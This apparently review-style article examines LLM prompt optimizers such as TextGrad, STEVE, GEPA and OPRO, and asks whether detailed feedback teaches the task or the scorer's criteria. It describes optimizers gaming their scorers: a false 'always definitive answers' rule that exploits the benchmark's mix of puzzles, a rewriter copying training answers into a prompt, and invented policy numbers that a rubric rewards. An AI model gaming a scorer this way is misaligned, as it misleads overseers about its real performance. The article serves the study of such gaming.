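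One of the prompt's eight sections told the model that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" and that it should never accept "unknown" prematurely. The claim is false, because in some of the puzzles a character's honesty can't be determined. Yet when Melcer and colleagues tested the sections separately, this one stood out for its effect on accuracy.

The false claim began with a mistake by the judge. The model had answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle. The judge scored this zero and marked all three as telling the truth, although one character's status could not be determined. The critique of the answers then generalized from this and similar cases to the rule that such puzzles always have definite answers. The critique of the prompt recommended emphasizing this rule, the rewriter added it, and later edits made it more forceful.

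In runs with the real reference answers, the critic had evidence that "unknown" was sometimes correct. These runs typically produced milder instructions, such as trying several approaches before concluding that the answer is unknown. This is better advice, but the model often followed it only partly, stopped early and scored lower.

Some of the improvement from the false instruction was probably genuine, since Claude had been answering "unknown" on puzzles it could solve. The rest depends on the mix of puzzles in the benchmark, where "unknown" is seldom right. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking. A model that always follows the instruction will get every indeterminate puzzle wrong, but it gains more than it loses as long as such puzzles are rare. Reporting accuracy on the indeterminate puzzles separately would expose the problem, but testing on new puzzles from the same benchmark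 wouldn't, because they have the same mix.

### What STEVE changes

Even when critiques are accurate, repeated edits can make a prompt worse. Xu, Li and colleagues attribute this partly to critiques of correct answers, such as the advice to shorten the answer about the eight animals. In one of their examples, editing a prompt in response to a failed case raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, while editing the same original prompt in response to a correct case lowered it to 38.5%.

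Learning only from failures also fills the prompt with rules for particular hard cases. After 12 rounds, accuracy in the same example had fallen from 88.9% to 73.2%, and the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The overgrown prompt that Xu, Li and colleagues print was for general yes/no questions, but it included a rule about whether television specials and spinoffs count as "projects." *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* reports a related pattern, in which adding training examples improved the results of textual gradients at first but later made them worse.

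STEVE makes two changes to TextGrad. It takes critiques only from examples that the model got wrong, and it checks each edit for damage to examples that the model could already handle. In each round, the rewriter produces three candidates from a critique of four failures. STEVE tests each candidate on those failures and on 20 examples that the original prompt got right. It accepts the best candidate only if

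improvement − λ × regression > 0

Improvement is the gain in accuracy on the four failures, and regression is any loss of accuracy on the other 20. The weight λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 each round. Suppose an edit fixes two of the four failures but breaks four of the other 20 examples. In the first round its value is 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, so STEVE can accept it. By the twelfth round λ is 2.6 and the value is −0.02, so STEVE rejects the same edit.

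Xu, Li and colleagues compared the methods on ten benchmarks, with three different models writing the critiques and GPT-3.5 answering the questions. TextGrad ended below the starting prompt in 5 of the 30 combinations, and STEVE in none. STEVE's average gain over the starting prompt was more than 15 percentage points. They repeated the comparison on four tasks with newer models, GPT-5.4 mini answering and GPT-5.4 writing the critiques:

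| Task | Starting prompt | ProTeGi | TextGrad | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting, extra hard | 18.0% | 20.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Geometric shapes, extra hard | 24.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 44.0% |
| Grade-school math | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Data science code | 27.5% | 32.1% | 32.0% | 32.5% |

The gains on the two extra-hard tasks are large. On math and code, the three optimizers are practically tied.

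Xu, Li and colleagues removed the two changes one at a time to separate their effects. On the original object-counting task, accuracy was 95.7% with the full method, 92.2% without the check for regressions, and 87.1% with critiques of both correct and wrong answers. With critiques of correct answers only, it was 76.1%, slightly below the starting prompt's 77.9%. The variant that critiqued both correct and wrong answers had exactly the same scores as TextGrad in the main comparison, on this task and on the other two benchmarks in the experiment. It may therefore have been plain TextGrad, without the regression check, in which case the experiment overstates the benefit of learning only from errors.

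The smaller differences are also uncertain, because the original test sets had between 23 and 100 questions. When Xu, Li and colleagues varied the number of examples in the regression check on object counting, accuracy was 92.0% with 5 examples, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40. A larger check should be more reliable, yet accuracy fell between 20 and 40 examples, so differences of a few points could be noise.

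The finding that critiques of correct answers do harm is hard to reconcile with Melcer and colleagues' results. When they supplied wrong reference answers, their critic must often have faulted correct answers, yet Claude's accuracy didn't measurably fall. The models may explain the difference, since GPT-3.5 is much weaker than Claude and may be more easily confused by bad instructions. What the critic is asked to do may also matter. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) describes an optimizer based on ProTeGi that deliberately draws its feedback from correct answers, in the form of "positive gradients."

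STEVE's check still relies on the original scorer. It could catch some of the harm from a ban on answering "unknown," because any indeterminate puzzles the model used to get right would count as regressions. It wouldn't catch the invented policy numbers in the customer support example, because the scorer gives those replies full marks.

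## GEPA and the comparisons of full feedback with scores alone

Many scorers produce text while working out a score, and a score-only optimizer discards it. GEPA passes this text to the rewriter, and its developers argue that this lets GEPA learn from far fewer examples. Later experiments have compared full feedback with scores alone more directly, and full feedback did better in most of them. However, "full feedback" can mean anything from a few extra numbers to complete logs of what a system did.

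### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) can optimize a system that has one prompt or several. A question-answering system, for example, may use one prompt to write search queries and another to summarize what the search finds. In the experiments that Agrawal and colleagues ran, each round of GEPA had five steps:

1. The program picks an existing version of the system and chooses one of its prompts to revise, taking the prompts in turn.
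2. It runs that version on a minibatch of three training examples and records the execution traces.
3. A feedback function returns a score for each example, plus any text the scorer produced, such as failed rubric items or compiler errors.
4. The rewriter reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the text, reflects on what went wrong, and writes a new prompt.
5. The program runs the new version on the same three examples. If the score improves, the version joins the pool and the program tests it on the whole validation set.

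The rewriter's instructions in step 4 make leakage more likely. The rewriter has to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, because the model may not have that information later. This is sensible for facts about unusual hardware, but the rewriter may also copy in reference answers or scoring details if the feedback contains them.

In step 1, GEPA favors prompts that are the best on at least one validation example. Suppose it has three prompts for the invented customer support task and has tested each on three emails:

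| Prompt | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

Prompt A scores best on two emails and B on one, so GEPA picks A for the next edit with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. It never picks C, although C has a much higher average than B. Prompt B evidently contains something that helps with emails like the third, and a search that kept only the prompts with the highest averages would discard B.

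### A privacy prompt and its two sub-scores

One of GEPA's six benchmarks, PUPA, tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without revealing private information. A trusted model rewrites the user's question, an untrusted model answers the rewritten version, and the trusted model turns that answer into a reply. The score combines the quality of the reply with how much personal information leaked.

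The feedback text for PUPA only broke the score down into those two parts. It contained no critique, so anything else the rewriter learned must have come from the execution traces or its own knowledge. The appendix to the GEPA paper prints the successive versions of the prompt that rewrites the question:

| Version | Score | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.26 | None (two sentences asking for a request that protects privacy) |
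| 2 | 90.99 | Quality as a second goal, ways to generalize names and dates, a required paragraph of reasoning |
| 4 | 94.44 | Examples based on particular queries, such as describing a course instead of giving its code |
| 5 | 94.67 | Advice on business details, such as client names and internal pressures |
| 11 | Highest in the run | Rules for generalizing system names, subscription types and technical jargon |

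The starting prompt mentions only privacy. Version 2 tells the model to "maximize the quality and relevance" of the request while minimizing leaks, which restates the two halves of the score. Every later version repeats both goals, and version 11 ends with them. Users presumably want both, so the restatement does no obvious harm. Most of the remaining text explains how to remove private details while keeping a request useful.

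The privacy rules become stricter over time, however, and not always sensibly. Version 5 allows the model to name a person if the name is widely known and essential to the task. Version 11 requires a generic description even then. Under Version 11, the model should handle a question about a particular person's life by asking the outside model for a four-paragraph summary about "a notable individual." This request leaks nothing, but the outside model can't supply any facts about the person. The rule may raise the average score and still fail users who ask such questions. Version 11 also includes a person's full name, apparently from a training query, as an example of what to remove.

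### GEPA against GRPO and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that receives only scores and adjusts a model's weights by comparing the scores of its answers to the same question. With the small model Qwen3 8B, the average score across the six benchmarks rose from 45.23 to 48.91 with GRPO and to 54.85 with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (runs of the system on one example) on each benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO did better only on AIME-2025, a math competition, where it scored 38.00 to GEPA's 32.00.

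GEPA looks even more efficient if one counts only the rollouts that gave the rewriter feedback. On four benchmarks, it needed between 6 and 179 of these to match GRPO's best validation score. Most of its rollouts tested new versions of the prompt on the validation set, and GEPA used only the scores from those.

The comparison with GRPO changes too much at once to isolate the value of feedback, since one method edits text and the other edits weights. The results for other prompt optimizers are more informative. MIPROv2 has a model propose instructions and sets of worked examples, then uses past scores to predict which combinations will do well. TextGrad and a related optimizer called Trace received the same feedback functions as GEPA, although neither could use feedback aimed at individual prompts in a larger system. These are some of the results with GPT-4.1 mini:

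| Optimizer | Uses feedback text | HotpotQA | PUPA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.00 | 78.57 | 53.03 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | No | 38.00 | 91.85 | 57.14 |
| MIPROv2, with worked examples | No | 58.00 | 83.37 | 58.67 |
| Trace | Yes | 60.33 | 74.18 | 56.30 |
| TextGrad | Yes | 62.33 | 85.68 | 59.14 |
| GEPA | Yes | 69.00 | 94.47 | 65.22 |

HotpotQA provides the best evidence that feedback helps. Its questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and the feedback named the relevant articles that the system had not yet found. All three optimizers that received this feedback gained at least 22 points, while the instruction-only version of MIPROv2 gained nothing. GEPA's prompt for the second search includes a useful lesson about the task, which is to look for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. However, MIPROv2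 also gained 20 points by adding worked examples.

On PUPA, the pattern is almost the reverse. MIPROv2, optimizing only instructions and using only scores, came within three points of GEPA and beat both TextGrad and Trace. Trace's final prompt scored lower than the starting prompt. The two sub-scores evidently added little beyond what a score-only search could find by trying enough prompts.

GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to edit also explains a good part of its lead. Agrawal and colleagues tested two simpler rules on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of GEPA, including the feedback, unchanged. Always editing the prompt with the best average raised the overall score by 6.05 points, and a beam search like ProTeGi's raised it by 5.11. GEPA's own rule raised it by 12.44, so about half of the improvement depended on the selection rule.

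### What a single number leaves out

The GEPA paper argues for rich feedback on the grounds that a language model can already read the record of a system's run and diagnose a mistake from one example. That record is mostly text, including the system's instructions, reasoning and tool calls, and often the steps the scorer took. A method that receives only the final score has to find the same mistake statistically, by comparing many runs.

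The invented support reply could score 0.6 in four ways, and a longer rubric can allow far more. With ten pass/fail items of equal weight, the score has 11 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits of information. The full list of passes and failures has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, or 10 bits, and 210 of them give a score of 0.6. A written explanation can add information that isn't in the list, such as why an item failed.

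This is a good argument that richer feedback speeds up learning. It is less relevant to what the optimizer learns, because a full list of failed items is equally helpful for satisfying a good rubric or a flawed one.

A search can make substantial progress with scores alone. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO and first tested it on small math problems, where the model saw only past guesses and their scores. After a trend from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next. In route planning, GPT-4 found the shortest route through 10 points in all five test problems, but never through 50 points.

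When OPRO optimizes prompts, it shows the rewriter the 20 best instructions so far, with their scores, and three training examples with their answers. It therefore isn't strictly a score-only method, but the rewriter gets no explanation of why an instruction did badly. On grade-school math, Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 80.2% with OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," and 71.8% with the standard "Let's think step by step." OPRO found its best instruction at step 107, but by step 6 it had already found "Let's do the math!", which was nearly as good in training.

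Some of OPRO's findings would be hard to put in a critique. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but an instruction that combined it with "step by step" scored 49.4%, lower than either original. A critic that read the model's wrong answers would be unlikely to predict this, but trial and error can find such differences without explaining them.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving the rewriter scores rounded to whole percentages, scores grouped into 20 bands, or only the instructions, without scores. The rewriter did better when given scores, which show how much better one instruction is than another.

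*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes feedback that indicates which way to change an answer from feedback that doesn't. Language models optimized much better with directional feedback. The researchers also built an optimizer that generates directional feedback from the history of earlier attempts.

### The same optimizer with and without side information

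A cleaner test keeps the optimizer the same and removes only the extra feedback. Agrawal and colleagues ran such a test in *optimize_anything*, which extends GEPA from prompts to any text, including program code.

The prompt experiment used the Facility Support Analysis dataset. In one condition, the scorer returned a total score and a sub-score for each aspect of the answer. In the other, it returned only the total. The optimizer reached a validation score of 0.80 after about 100 rollouts with sub-scores and about 600 without them. On the test set, the final prompts scored 86.32 when optimized with sub-scores and 82.5 when optimized with the total alone.

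These figures are evidence for itemized scores, not for written critiques, because the extra information contained no prose. The sub-scores still showed which parts of the scoring the rewriter should work on. They may also have improved the selection of prompts, since the system can keep any prompt that is the best on a single aspect, just as GEPA keeps any prompt that is the best on a single example. If it did so here, some of the improvement came from selection and would have occurred even if the rewriter had never received the sub-scores.

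The speedup is much larger than the difference in final scores. The sub-scores would greatly help a team that can run only 100 rollouts. With many more rollouts, their advantage would be 3.8 points, but the paper gives a single test score for each condition, so it is hard to know how much of that is chance.

The other two experiments were on code and used much richer feedback. In one, the system wrote kernels, which are short programs that run on a graphics processor. It received compiler errors with line numbers, examples of wrong outputs, excerpts from the documentation, and the speed of each kernel relative to a standard version. In the other, it wrote an algorithm to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The feedback included overlaps, boundary violations, and a picture of the result.

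| Experiment | Measure | Score only | With side information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, optimized separately | Share at least 10% faster than the standard version | 12.9% | 32.3% |
| Kernels, optimized separately | Average speed relative to the standard version | 1.15× | 4.11× |
| Kernels, optimized together | Share at least 10% faster than the standard version | 0% | 40% |
| Kernels, optimized together | Average speed relative to the standard version | 1.03× | 1.15× |
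| Circle packing | Total radius as a share of the best result | 93.96% | 100% |

The benchmark has 31 kernels, so the first row corresponds to four kernels without side information and ten with it. The average of 4.11× probably reflects a few kernels with very large speedups, since only about a third of the kernels were at least 10% faster.

These results are better evidence about learning the task than the prompt experiment is. The total radius is exactly what the circle-packing algorithm is supposed to maximize, and a kernel that runs faster and produces correct output is close to what a programmer wants. A compiler error also identifies a real fault in the program. An optimizer therefore has less room to learn the scorer's criteria without getting better at the task.

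### Traces and summaries

Two 2026 papers tested a middle option, giving the optimizer a written summary of what happened instead of the full record. In both, a coding agent replaces the rewriter and optimizes a harness, the code that builds a language model's prompts, stores information and processes the model's answers. The agent can search files from every earlier attempt.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, compared three versions of this agent on text classification. All three could read the code and scores of earlier harnesses. One had nothing else, another also had summaries written by a language model, and the third had the full execution traces, including prompts, outputs and tool calls. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, reported a similar comparison. The figures are accuracy in percent:

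| Feedback | Lee and colleagues, median harness | Lee and colleagues, best harness | Mukherjee and Tanjim, best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| Full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 |

In both papers, optimizers did far better with full traces than with scores alone. In *Meta-Harness*, even the median harness found with traces was more accurate than the best one found without them.

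The results for summaries are less certain. Mukherjee and Tanjim conclude that summaries are worse than no text at all, and suggest that a summary hides which of several model calls caused a failure. But their three figures nearly match those of Lee and colleagues, even though the two experiments used different data and models. Their figure for summaries, 34.9, also matches the earlier paper's median, not its best result. Elsewhere, *MoMHa* reports an average accuracy of 73% in text classification, well above the 57% it lists as the best in this comparison. If the 34.9 is a median, summaries did little harm. In the earlier paper, they lowered the best result by 2.6 points and left the median almost unchanged.

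Mukherjee and Tanjim also ran a broader comparison on ten tasks and found much smaller differences. The agent optimized a reward that combined accuracy, safety and the amount of text the model processed. One version received the full traces and the other received only the combined reward. Both averaged 0.539 accuracy on the seven tasks that measured ability. On the three safety tasks, where the model had to refuse requests that were dangerous for a particular user and help with the rest, the scores were 0.781 with traces and 0.754 without.

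Even that small difference may not come from the traces. The agent with traces also saw separate figures for accuracy, safety and length, while the other agent saw only one combined figure. Knowing that a change had lowered safety might have been enough to produce the improvement.

Results from harness experiments don't apply directly to prompts. A harness may make several model calls in sequence, and a total score doesn't show which call went wrong. A single prompt has no such sequence, so a full log helps its rewriter less.

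### Critiques that cover several criteria

*When Gradients Collide* reports a case in which detailed written feedback often failed to help. In the study, judges rated news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency, and an optimizer based on TextGrad revised the judges' own prompts to try to make their ratings agree better with those of human experts.

One model commented on the judge's errors, a second suggested edits and a third rewrote the instructions. The researchers varied whether each model handled one criterion at a time or all four together. They also included a baseline in which each criterion had its own prompt and optimization run.

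The suggested edits became much vaguer when they had to cover all four criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how closely each set focused on a single criterion, and the average rating fell from 9.0 out of 10 to 3.7. The rewriter followed the edits about equally well in every condition, so the instructions it wrote became vaguer too.

With judges from the Qwen3 family, 6 of the 10 settings never improved on a starting prompt that just told the judge to rate from 1 to 5. The loss of focus can't fully explain this, because three of those six settings had separate, focused edits for each criterion. The largest improvement for a prompt that covered all four criteria was only 0.012, on a scale where 1 means the judge ranks the summaries exactly as people do. It came from a setting in which every model handled the criteria together. Each setting had only three runs.

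A second problem arose when the best separately optimized instructions were combined in one prompt. The average correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.305 to 0.220, below the simple starting prompt's 0.284. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four, and the researchers think the longer one influenced the judge too much.

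When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v4, which is newer and stronger, every setting improved. Joint edits, which covered all four criteria, were still much vaguer than separate edits, scoring 4.25 out of 10 for specificity compared with 8.78. But when a single rewriter handled all the criteria, both kinds of edit raised the correlation by 0.039. Vague advice may therefore do little harm if the rewriter is capable enough.

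None of these settings used scores alone, so the experiment can't show whether the judges would have done better without written feedback. It shows that more feedback can make a prompt longer without improving it, much like the overlong prompts in the STEVE experiments. The result is unusually easy to interpret because the purpose of the task was to agree with human experts.

### Which information helps

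Execution traces and evaluation traces both appear to help, but the comparisons rarely separate their effects. The sub-scores in the *optimize_anything* prompt experiment contain only evaluation information. The logs in *Meta-Harness* are execution traces, and they raised the accuracy of both the median and the best harness by about 15 points over scores alone.

To judge whether the rewriter is learning the task or the scorer's criteria, it is probably better to ask whether the feedback would remain useful under a different scorer than to ask where it came from. A compiler error belongs to the evaluation trace, but it would be just as useful if someone replaced the scorer. The comment that a support reply lacks a policy number would be useful only if the new scorer also checked for one.

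Sometimes the most useful part of feedback is outside knowledge. In one experiment in the GEPA paper, GPT-4o wrote kernels for a specialized AMD chip, and the feedback function used each error message to look up relevant passages in technical manuals. Without the manuals or GEPA, GPT-4o could revise its kernels up to ten times using compiler errors and speed measurements, but the kernels used only 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. Giving the model the manuals directly raised this to 16.33%, and GEPA raised it to 30.52%. A single GEPA prompt reached 26.85% even though the model couldn't consult the manuals while working, so the prompt itself must have contained much of the necessary knowledge. However, GEPA optimized its prompts on the same kernels used to report these results, so the gains may not extend to new ones.

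### Gains measured by the same scorer

The scorer that supplied the feedback also measured nearly all of these gains, on new examples. This matters less for math answers, circle packing or agreement with human ratings, where the score is close to the task itself. It matters more for PUPA and for the sub-scores in the *optimize_anything* prompt experiment, because an optimizer given the breakdown of the total score should be better at raising it whether or not the work improves. Researchers have since tested this more directly by running GEPA on a research agent with and without itemized feedback, and on deliberately flawed rewards.

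Transfer between models doesn't show whether critiques teach the task or the scorer's criteria either. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts for Qwen3 8B and then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini, raising its average score by 9 points. The prompts evidently contain more than tricks that suit one model. But the scorer stayed the same, and instructions that satisfy its criteria could transfer as well as instructions that improve the work.

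Two papers include more independent checks. For *optimize_anything*, five people compared optimized images with a model's first attempts and unanimously preferred the optimized ones for all four subjects, which suggests that the judge in that experiment rewarded real improvements. Mukherjee and Tanjim had a second judge regrade the answers on the safety tasks, and it agreed with the first on about nine in ten. Neither check shows that the extra feedback caused the improvement, because the image experiment had no score-only condition and the second judge compared *MoMHa* with the earlier Meta-Harness system, not with the version that received only the combined reward.

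IFBench, the instruction-following benchmark in the GEPA paper, comes closest to changing the criteria between training and testing. It checks whether a model obeys constraints on its output, such as using a word at least three times, and the feedback listed which constraints each answer had met or missed. The test set used kinds of constraints that never appeared in training or validation, so a prompt tailored to the training constraints would have little advantage. GEPA gained 1.7 points on IFBench with Qwen3 8B and 4.9 with GPT-4.1 mini, less than its average gains of 9.6 and 12.2 points across the six benchmarks.

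With Qwen3 8B, two variants of GEPA did worse on the new constraints than the starting prompts, which scored 36.90. The variant that always edited the prompt with the best average scored 30.44, and the one that merged prompts from different branches of the search scored 28.23. Merging worked well with GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 55.95, so new kinds of constraints don't always cause a decline. But with Qwen3 8B, both variants chose prompts for doing well on the familiar constraints, and those prompts made the model worse at following unfamiliar ones.

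## A research agent optimized with itemized feedback and with a single number

Lumer and colleagues tested whether breaking down a score makes a difference when GEPA optimizes an agent that writes research reports with citations. They gave the rewriter either itemized feedback or a single number, then scored the resulting prompts on topics not used during optimization. The prompts written with itemized feedback scored higher. Lumer and colleagues also concluded that more informative feedback leads to less gaming, but their evidence for that is much weaker.

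### The agent and its score

The agent has two parts, each with its own prompt. An orchestrator plans the work and sets the structure of the report, and a researcher searches a fixed collection of news articles for evidence. GPT-5.4 ran the agent and GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts. Each task is a question with a known answer, and the score for a report is

answer check × (0.25 × links + 0.30 × relevance + 0.30 × factual support + 0.15 × numbering)

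The answer check is 1 if the report gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a report with a wrong answer scores zero however good its citations are. The next three items are averages over the report's citations. A citation earns the link point if its address is in the collection, the relevance point if the source is on the claim's subject, and the factual support point if the source supports the specific claim. Language models judge relevance and factual support from the first 5,000 characters of the cited page. The numbering score depends on whether the citations run in order and match the source list.

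Suppose a report answers correctly and has four properly numbered citations with valid addresses. Three of the sources are relevant, and two support the claims they are cited for. The score is 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.775. If all four sources were relevant but none supported its claim, the report would still score 0.70.

The itemized feedback named each component and quoted the judges' reasons for the weakest citations. The rewriter could therefore read that a link had failed, or that a page covered the right subject but lacked the figure in the claim.

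GEPA had 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and a budget of 240 rollouts per run. Lumer and colleagues kept another 500 tasks for testing. The three sets covered 12, 12 and 254 topics, and no topic appeared in more than one set.

### Gains on new topics

In the main run, the average test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain of 0.079 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.107. Scores rose on 287 tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. Two more runs with the same settings also produced clear gains:

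| Run | Validation gain | Test gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.107 | 0.106 |

Lumer and colleagues broke down the main run's improvement on 200 of the test tasks. The link score rose from 0.827 to 0.913, relevance from 0.804 to 0.898, and factual support from 0.527 to 0.622. The share of reports that passed the answer check rose less, from 89.5% to 92.5%. Numbering was already perfect.

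It made sense to work on factual support. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, GPT-5.4, produced research reports in which every link worked and 93.7% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of the citations supported their claims.

The optimized agent also seems to have worked differently. In a small check on six questions, it processed 32% more tokens per question, mostly because it read more source material, while its reports stayed about the same length. But more reading doesn't always improve citations. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17%, so the new prompt must have done more than increase the agent's reading.

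### The memorized answer key

The validation gain in the main run was more than twice the test gain. A likely reason is that the winning prompt listed training questions with their answers and source addresses, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts." One entry gave the number of languages a certain model supports, and another gave the date of a central bank's policy decision. These entries took up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's, or nearly half of the total. They began with the first edit that GEPA accepted.

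To test whether the answer key in the prompt helped, Lumer and colleagues scored the original and winning prompts on the 24 training questions. The gain was 0.090, close to the 0.079 on new topics. It was nearly the same for the 12 questions on topics with answers copied into the prompt (0.089) as for the other 12 (0.090). About 92% of the reports passed the answer check with either prompt. The agent could evidently find most of the answers by searching, so the key added little.

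A gain measured on 24 questions could easily be off by 0.1, so the unchanged rate of correct answers is better evidence than the similar gains. The key is also unlikely to explain the high validation scores, because a list of training answers would have been little use on the validation questions. They shared no topics with the training questions, and GEPA's rewriter has no access to them.

Lumer and colleagues also wrote 96 new questions about the training topics. The gain was 0.071 on topics with memorized answers and 0.154 on the others. They interpreted this as a sign that the answer key slightly hurt performance, but with 48 questions in each group, the difference could be chance.

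In this experiment, the rewriter copied a great many answers without raising the score. Copying might raise it in a narrower field, where the same facts come up repeatedly. But stored answers can go out of date, and an agent that relies on them may stop looking for current ones.

### Why the validation scores were too high

Lumer and colleagues think the most likely cause of the difference is that the optimizer picks the prompt with the highest validation score. Every validation score is partly luck, and the top prompt has probably had more good luck than the others. Its score will therefore tend to fall on new tasks even if nothing is wrong with the prompt. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

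A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. If K prompts are equally good and their measured gains have independent random errors with standard deviation e, the gain of the apparent winner will be too high by an average of

e × κ(K)

Here κ(K) is the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.27 for six. The main run's test results imply that the gain on a single task had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average gain over 24 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.32 / √24 = 0.065. GEPA produced six new prompts in that run, so the winner's curse alone could overstate the gain by about 0.08. The overstatement would be smaller if the prompts shared the same errors or one was much better than the rest.

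The starting prompt also happened to score lower on the validation tasks (0.672) than on the test tasks (0.702), which accounts for 0.03 of the main run's difference of 0.123.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found similar differences where there was no judge to exploit. It used GEPA to write prompts for sorting questions and bank customers' messages into categories, and a program checked each answer against a fixed label. With 16 validation examples, the reported gains on the two tasks were 38.8 and 18.8 percentage points, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. With 256 validation examples, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The contrast between small and large validation sets remained when the searches ran longer.

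A large difference between validation and test gains is therefore weak evidence of gaming when the validation set is small. The comparison of itemized and single-number feedback relies on such a difference.

### Four kinds of feedback

Lumer and colleagues compared settings by changing one feature of the scorer or its feedback at a time, keeping the agent, tasks, rewriter and budget the same. The reference setting had detailed scores, one round of judging and itemized feedback. In one variation, they reduced the scores to three levels. In another, they had every report judged three times and combined the results. In the last, they gave the rewriter only the total score.

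Each setting had two runs. Lumer and colleagues then rescored every final prompt on the same 120 tasks, none of which shared a topic with the training or validation sets, using the reference setting's scorer. They call the gain on these tasks transfer, and they define the gaming gap as

gaming gap = validation gain under the setting's own scorer − transfer

The averages were as follows:

| Setting | Validation gain | Transfer | Gaming gap | Spread of transfer between runs |
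|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (itemized) | +0.118 | +0.075 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Three-level scores (itemized) | +0.150 | +0.079 | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| Repeated judging (itemized) | +0.109 | +0.059 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Single number | +0.040 | −0.021 | 0.061 | 0.030 |

All three itemized settings improved on new topics, while the single-number setting got slightly worse. Lumer and colleagues argue that a rewriter can write a rule that helps elsewhere only if the feedback shows what failed. Without that information, its edits may do well in validation by chance and not help beyond it.

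They base their conclusion about gaming on the third column of figures. The gap was largest with three-level scores and with a single number, the two settings that returned the least information, and smallest in the reference setting. They infer that low-information scoring led to more gaming and that more detailed scoring did not.

### How far the comparison supports that conclusion

The gaps for the reference and single-number settings differ by 0.018. In the three main runs, which also had detailed scores and itemized feedback, the gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160. With two runs per setting, a difference of 0.018 provides almost no evidence about the effect of the feedback.

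The single-number average is especially unreliable because one of its two runs never accepted a new prompt. If that run counts as zero change on both measures, the other run must have gained about 0.08 in validation and lost about 0.04 on the test tasks. The reported gap of 0.061 between validation and test is then half the other run's gap. The loss of 0.04 could also be chance, since a result from 120 tasks has a margin of error of nearly 0.06.

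The three-level setting doesn't fit the idea that itemized feedback prevents gaming, either, because its feedback was itemized and it had the largest gap. That gap mixes two scales, though, since the validation gain uses three-level scores and the transfer figure uses detailed ones.

The evidence that itemized feedback improves transfer is stronger. The averages and spreads imply that all six runs with itemized feedback gained on new topics, while neither single-number run did. If the settings made no difference, the two single-number runs would be the two lowest of the eight only one time in 28. Lumer and colleagues describe the averages as directional, but they treat the failure of single-number feedback as one of the more reliable findings.

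The limit of 240 rollouts may have contributed to that failure by ending the single-number searches too early. Agrawal and colleagues' optimizer needed about six times as many rollouts without sub-scores as with them.

This scoring formula also gives a report with excellent citations and one wrong answer the same zero as a report with nothing right. *Object Aligner* (2026), which tested feedback on structured outputs, found that feedback helped more when a single score hid more of the task's structure, and added nothing when the score already made the error easy to locate. Itemized feedback may therefore have had an unusually large advantage here.

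The single-number setting removed the component names, the sub-scores and the judges' written reasons together, so the comparison can't show whether the rewriter needed the reasons or would have done as well with four numbers alone.

### What the gaming gap leaves out

Even a much larger version of the experiment would have trouble detecting criteria leakage with the gaming gap, because this measure counts a trick as successful transfer if it raises scores equally on validation and new inputs. In the invented customer support example, the prompt that demands a policy number gains 0.4 on both the validation emails and new ones, so the gap is zero.

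Wahi's gap compares the score with the value of the work. The gaming gap compares gains in score on two sets of tasks, so it can reveal gains that came from luck in validation or from rules that suit only certain examples. Using the same scorer makes the four settings comparable, but that scorer also rewards the items that the itemized feedback described to the rewriter. Transfer shows that the agent met these criteria on new topics, but not whether readers would prefer its reports.

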